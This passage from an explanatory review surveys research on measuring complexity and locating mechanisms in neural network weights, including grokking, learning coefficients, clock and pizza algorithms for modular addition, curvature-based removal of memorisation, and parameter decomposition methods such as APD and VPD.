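A second measure gives a different result for the period before generalisation. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights and divided their binary digits into small blocks. They scored each block by how often very simple computers produce it when running all possible short programs, counting more common blocks as simpler. Random starting weights have a relative complexity of about 100%. In a grokking experiment on arithmetic modulo 97, complexity stayed high while the network memorised the training examples, then fell once the loss on new examples had reached zero.

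The two measures give different results for the early phase because they treat the random starting weights differently. An untrained network performs at chance, as does one whose weights are all zero, so DeMoss and colleagues' method can discard almost everything at the start, whereas Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' method counts the random pattern itself as information.

Both measures fall late in training, but the fall may reflect the removal of memorised answers more than the learning of the rule. Nanda and colleagues describe a clean-up phase in which training removes the weights that stored individual answers. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that complexity kept falling after the network had generalised, which fits this explanation.

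### Capacity and speed

A network with room to memorise its training set doesn't necessarily do so. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested this with two-layer transformers of many widths, trained on half of all divisions modulo a prime. For the prime 97, the answers contain about 31,000 bits, so a model needs about 39,000 parameters to store them at the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Many models above this size generalised without any delay, whereas they should have memorised first and generalised later if capacity were decisive.

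The paper proposes that whether a model memorises or generalises depends on which is faster. It reports how long each model took to memorise an equivalent set of random labels, and how long it took to generalise on division. Memorisation time rose exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the labels filled. By the fitted formula, labels that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 passes through the data to memorise, while labels that fill half take about 3,100. Larger models therefore memorise the same data much faster.

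For each of ten primes, the researchers found the model size at which memorising became as fast as generalising, and compared it with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed grokking. The two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. Extrapolating the fitted formulas suggested that no model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. The researchers found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The time to generalise may include some memorisation, so the two processes aren't fully separate. Still, the results suggest that how much a model can store isn't enough to predict whether it will first memorise the answers or learn a rule.

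### Learning coefficients across training stages

Language models don't usually switch from a memorised list to a general rule all at once, but they do acquire recognisable components. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

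| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

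An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. It relies on previous-token heads in the first layer, which add information about the preceding token to each position. Together, these heads form an induction circuit.

The estimated learning coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the first part of this circuit formed. New structure therefore doesn't always raise the measured complexity, although Fisher information did rise in the small network as new features appeared. The theory explains why more data can justify a solution with a lower loss and a higher coefficient, but Hoogland and colleagues say that the falls in the coefficient are not yet fully explained. They suggest that interaction between heads may be involved.

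They also studied a transformer with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without context. It learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. The coefficient then fell over two long stages, up to step 320,000, while the model improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the activations, shrank to zero. This made the output insensitive to many other weights, which may explain part of the fall.

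Other training runs had similar stages, so the boundaries aren't specific to one random seed. But the heads of the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, so a boundary doesn't show when a structure starts to form. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers chose which changes to look for. They acknowledge that someone still has to interpret any change the coefficient reveals.

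### The clock and the pizza

These results illustrate the main objection to inferring a network's structure from the amount of information in its weights. Measured complexity fell when networks generalised in modular arithmetic, when a language model began forming an induction circuit, and when a regression model became more fragile, so we can't tell from a fall alone which of these happened. More generally, we can't identify a mechanism from its complexity alone, because many different mechanisms can have the same complexity.

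*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known example of different mechanisms for one task. It describes two algorithms for modular addition, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The network represents a number a by the coordinates (cos θ_a, sin θ_a), with θ_a = 2πfa/n, where n is the modulus and f determines the spacing.

The clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

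cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at the angle (θ_a + θ_b)/2 and a distance of |cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| from the centre, or in the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. The network then doubles the angle, which removes this ambiguity. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, set out, the resulting score is

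|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

On a 12-hour clock face with f = 1, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 90° and 120°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 210°, which is 7. The pizza algorithm finds their midpoint, 105°, and doubles it, which also gives 7. But the pizza algorithm fails on 0 and 6 because they are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre and every answer gets a score of zero. Networks use several values of f at once, so other circles can help with such pairs. The clock algorithm doesn't have this weakness, but it has to multiply its inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

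No published study appears to have compared the description lengths or learning coefficients of clock and pizza networks. The example shows that one task can have two solutions, but not that they are equally complex. Even if their values differed, a researcher would need another method to find out which value belonged to which algorithm.

Later work also disputes that trained networks use two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks differ in their details but carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

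Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally in the networks they studied. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and grouped the first-layer units by the value of f they used. Before ReLU, a typical unit computes

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

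(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

All the units in a group then depend on the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average. The researchers found this pattern in both kinds of transformer. In the original clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within the groups they examined. A simpler network that received the two inputs side by side needed four dimensions, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

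Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc of averages as a projection of the torus, and regard all these networks as using versions of the same solution. On that view, two networks can need different numbers of dimensions without using fundamentally different algorithms. So whether two networks count as doing the same thing depends on the level of description. This disagreement was possible only because researchers examined how groups of units respond to their inputs, and they could not have settled it with the total number of bits in the weights.

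### Measuring one component at a time

One reply to the objection is to take many measurements instead of one. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of two-layer language model and adapted the learning coefficient in two ways. To measure one attention head, they varied only its weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. To measure what mattered for a particular kind of data, they calculated the loss on that data instead of the original training text.

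The heads' curves were similar early in training, then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Heads with lower coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. This is good evidence that the coefficient reflects how much a head has to specify. But the researchers could not have confidently grouped the heads from their final values alone.

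Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training when measured on the original data, but on computer code one had a significantly higher coefficient. This suggested that it had partly specialised in patterns common in code. To check, the researchers disabled each head and compared which predictions got worse. Disabling the head with the higher coefficient did more damage to predictions of repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

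The method also led Wang and colleagues to a previously unknown circuit. They measured the heads' coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simpler multigrams. The coefficients of some first-layer heads fell late in training, although disabling these heads still harmed the prediction of multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads had stopped storing simple sequences and had started passing information to heads in the second layer.

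To test this, they took a second-layer head that matched brackets and replaced the signals it received from the first-layer heads with average values. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. They knew where to look from the coefficients, but needed this intervention to show that the heads were working together.

The evidence comes from a small model without MLP layers, and the true coefficients are unknown. Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to rank the heads correctly, but don't guarantee that the values are accurate. Their category of multigram heads includes every head that didn't fit another type, so some of these heads may have functions that nobody has identified.

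## Locating information in particular weights and mechanisms

Measuring the learning coefficient of an attention head assumes that the head is a sensible unit to measure. But a mechanism could use parts of several heads, and one head could be part of several mechanisms. Several methods therefore look for combinations of weights that matter for the same inputs, wherever those weights are in the architecture.

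### Curvature averaged over many examples

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the curvature of the loss to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example curves sharply, because a small change to the weights stops the network from recognising the example. Merullo and colleagues point out that this pattern reverses when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised example and zero for the rest. The average curvature is 1 in the direction the examples share and 0.1 in the other.

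Both directions contain information. By the Gaussian formula for description length, with λ = β = 1 and the loss summed over all 1,000 examples, the shared direction takes 4.3 bits and the other takes 2.6. A total would combine these figures, whereas sorting by average curvature separates the two directions.

The full Fisher matrix of a language model is far too large to calculate, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. Let a be the activations that enter W, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC needs only two small matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and G (the average of ggᵀ). If v_j and u_i are their principal directions, then

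W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

Each piece of W maps activations along v_j to outputs along u_i. Its curvature is the eigenvalue of A for v_j times the eigenvalue of G for u_i. If A has eigenvalues of 5 and 1, and G has 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature pieces to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. With a share of 60%, it would keep only the piece with a curvature of 20.

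Merullo and colleagues made a curvature-based edit to MLP weights in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edit reduced the share of memorised passages that the model could continue exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on examples of the text to be suppressed, the model could still continue 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature-based edit doesn't need such examples, although the researchers used some to decide which layers to edit. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

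The damage to other abilities was uneven:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model's reasoning was unchanged, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy in naming the person who runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city barely changed.

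The model may have memorised its arithmetic, but a precise algorithm that few inputs use would also have low average curvature, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Their method shows how widely the model uses a direction in its weights, which a measure of total information can't, but not what the direction computes.

The language-model results are also weaker evidence for curvature than they first appear. A simpler edit ignores curvature and deletes the smallest singular values of some weight matrices. It left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that the researchers trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The curvature-based edit reduced the share of these images given their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5%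 to 66.5%, although the classifier had never seen those true labels during training. The classifier had evidently learned a general rule from the other images, and the memorised exceptions had been overriding it. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting singular values raised the share given their true label to only 58.9%, and accuracy on new images to only 67.8%.

### Degeneracy and the interaction basis

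Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that degeneracy makes networks harder to interpret, because the particular weight setting that training found can obscure the structure it shares with every other setting that computes the same function. The paper identifies three sources of degeneracy inside a network:

- **Dependent activations.** If two units have the same activation on every training input, the next layer can increase the weight on one and reduce the weight on the other by the same amount without any effect.
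- **Dependent gradients.** If later layers use only the sum of two units' outputs, the weights leading into those units can change in ways that raise one output and lower the other equally.
- **Synchronised ReLUs.** If two ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs, the network can add a tenth of the second unit's incoming weights to the first unit's, and adjust the next layer to compensate.

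To measure total degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues propose an effective parameter count, which is twice the learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance. They replace the training loss with the squared difference from the original network's outputs, because two networks can have the same average loss but make different mistakes. For Murfet's ten weights, whose learning coefficient is 4, the count is 8.

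They also argue that modular networks, whose parts interact little with one another, are likely to be more degenerate. If training favours degenerate solutions, it would then tend to produce modules, and degeneracy could help researchers find them. They develop a measure for finding modules this way, but describe the underlying argument as heuristic.

The interaction basis is a proposed set of coordinates for each layer's activations that removes the degeneracy due to dependent activations and gradients. It is meant to leave fewer connections between layers to interpret. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a version of this idea. In networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, the method produced sparser interactions than principal component analysis, a standard way to choose coordinates, but it gave no substantial improvement in language models.

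A change of coordinates also can't give a layer more directions than it has dimensions. This is a serious limit if networks use superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, avoid this limit by splitting up the weights instead of the activations. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length that add up to it. Training repeats four steps:

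1. Adjust the components so that their sum gets closer to the original weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Run the network with only the most influential components, and adjust them so that its output matches the original.
4. Penalise the components in use if their weight matrices have a high rank. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, so rank is a rough measure of how much machinery a component contains.

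Braun and colleagues derive these goals from the minimum description length principle. Suppose there are C components, and stating how strongly an input uses one direction of a component takes α bits. Describing the components that an input uses then takes

Σ (log₂ C + α × rank) bits,

where the sum covers only those components, and a component's rank is added up over all layers. The logarithm is the cost of naming a component.

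The formula determines when to merge two components. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, naming and describing two rank-one components separately takes 36 bits, while a single rank-two component takes 26. If an input uses only one of the two, keeping them separate takes 18 bits, compared with 26 for the merged component. Merging therefore gives a shorter description on average if more than about 44% of the inputs that use either component use both.

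This description length differs from Hinton and van Camp's because it counts the bits needed to describe which components of the network a given input uses, but not the bits needed to describe the components themselves. It therefore doesn't measure how much the network has retained about its training set.

A similar score works for explanations of activations. Sparse autoencoders describe each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Naming an entry takes more bits when the dictionary is larger, so a description with fewer entries can be longer. With 8 bits for each entry's strength, 20 entries from a dictionary of 1,024 take 360 bits, whereas 18 entries from a dictionary of about a million take 504. If the two descriptions are equally accurate, the first scores better. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed judging sparse autoencoders this way,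 under the name MDL-SAEs.

### Toy models with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compressed five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. Each input has its own column of weights, so the natural decomposition has five components with one column each. Singular value decomposition can find at most two components in this network, but APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.998), but their magnitudes were about 11% too small.

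Another network had to compute 100 functions, x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. Deleting half of the components barely changed the output if the components for the current input remained, but greatly increased the error if those components were deleted. Some components also contained part of a second function. This happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, although most components still matched a single function.

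APD isn't practical for large networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the results depend heavily on the training settings, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components an input uses. Gradients can also give poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. A small network predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. The output must therefore survive partial or complete removal of a subcomponent with an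 importance of 0, while a subcomponent with an importance of 1 is left intact. A penalty on importance pushes the predictions towards 0. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones. Researchers still have to group the subcomponents if a mechanism spans several layers.

### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embeddings. Removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random had proved too weak a test, because removing some rare combinations of them still ruined the output. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging combinations during training.

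VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which 205 on average mattered for any one token. Naming 205 out of 10,000 takes about 2,700 bits. Many had recognisable roles. Subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads, and measuring one head at a time would miss this.

The decomposition loses some of the model's ability. Using only the subcomponents that VPD identified as important for each token raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after 12% of its training.

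The researchers also tested whether they could use the decomposition to change the model. They found a subcomponent that helped to complete emoticons, and rewrote its output so that the model would favour "o" after a colon. The edit worked. It had more side effects than a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples, but fewer on the rest of the model's text than an adapter trained on only ten. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

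### Interference weights

Superposition makes it harder to read a mechanism directly from the weights. If three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, a unit that responds to the first with strength 1 also responds to each of the others with strength −0.5. Some connections therefore exist only because the network has too few dimensions to make its features orthogonal.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic found such connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. They multiplied the model's weight matrices together to get what they call virtual weights, the direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to the outputs raised the probability of "utions". Because "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data, this connection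 could only make the model's predictions worse.

The researchers measured each virtual weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, estimated with the Fisher information. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. The link from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN", because other parts of the model almost always outweighed its effect. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size revealed plausible continuations such as "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

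Across the model, the most effective virtual weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the model had 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of its actual weights, so keeping only the 2.4% that account for 90% of the estimated helpfulness would still leave about 8 million.

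Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser if it were described with a better set of features, and that a better way of ranking the current connections would not help much. They expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find.

### Whether the shortest description is the true mechanism

Parameter decomposition assumes that the components which give the shortest description of a network are its actual mechanisms. This would be wrong if the description had to match only the network's outputs. For example, a network might have memorised a large multiplication table, but the shortest program that gives the same answers would multiply. Braun and colleagues therefore require the components to add up to the network's weights, so the description has to account for how this particular network works.

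That requirement isn't enough by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for each training input, chosen only to give the right output, and one more component to make the sum correct. Each input then uses a single component, which takes 20 bits to name if there are a million inputs. The description could be very short, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes its answers.

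They reply that unused components must be removable in any combination, partly or completely, without changing the output. The invented components fail this test because leaving some of them in disrupts the computation. Two components that cancel each other out also fail, because they can be removed together but not separately.

But this test can also reject a good decomposition. Suppose that 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Their total is typically only about 0.1 in either direction, but an adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5. VPD limits this problem by making the adversary choose the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise in each text.

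The language model's decomposition still fails under a long enough search for damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is necessary. They suggest requiring only that the decomposition withstand the removals researchers would realistically make. A short description could then leave out circuits that matter only in extremely rare cases, and they accept that this would make it only mostly faithful to the network.

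Rank can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. If two unrelated circuits read from directions v₁ and v₂ but write to the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Counting components and ranks therefore gives no reason to separate the circuits. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is used, so one used 500 times adds more to the penalty than two used 250 times each. The researchers justify this by arguing that weights used more often need to be stated more precisely, although they chose the formula largely by experiment.

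Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a computation's description can also get longer when the algorithm hasn't changed, because the same computation can have a higher rank when it is spread over two layers than when it is in one. They speculate that a version of the learning coefficient for individual parts of a network could replace rank.

Another difficulty is that components have to add up, but the network's nonlinear functions can make their effects depend on one another. Braun and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether real networks store their mechanisms additively. Even a correct list of components wouldn't explain how they interact to produce an answer. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation, and say that finding a general way to measure the simplicity of a component's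 computation is still an open problem.
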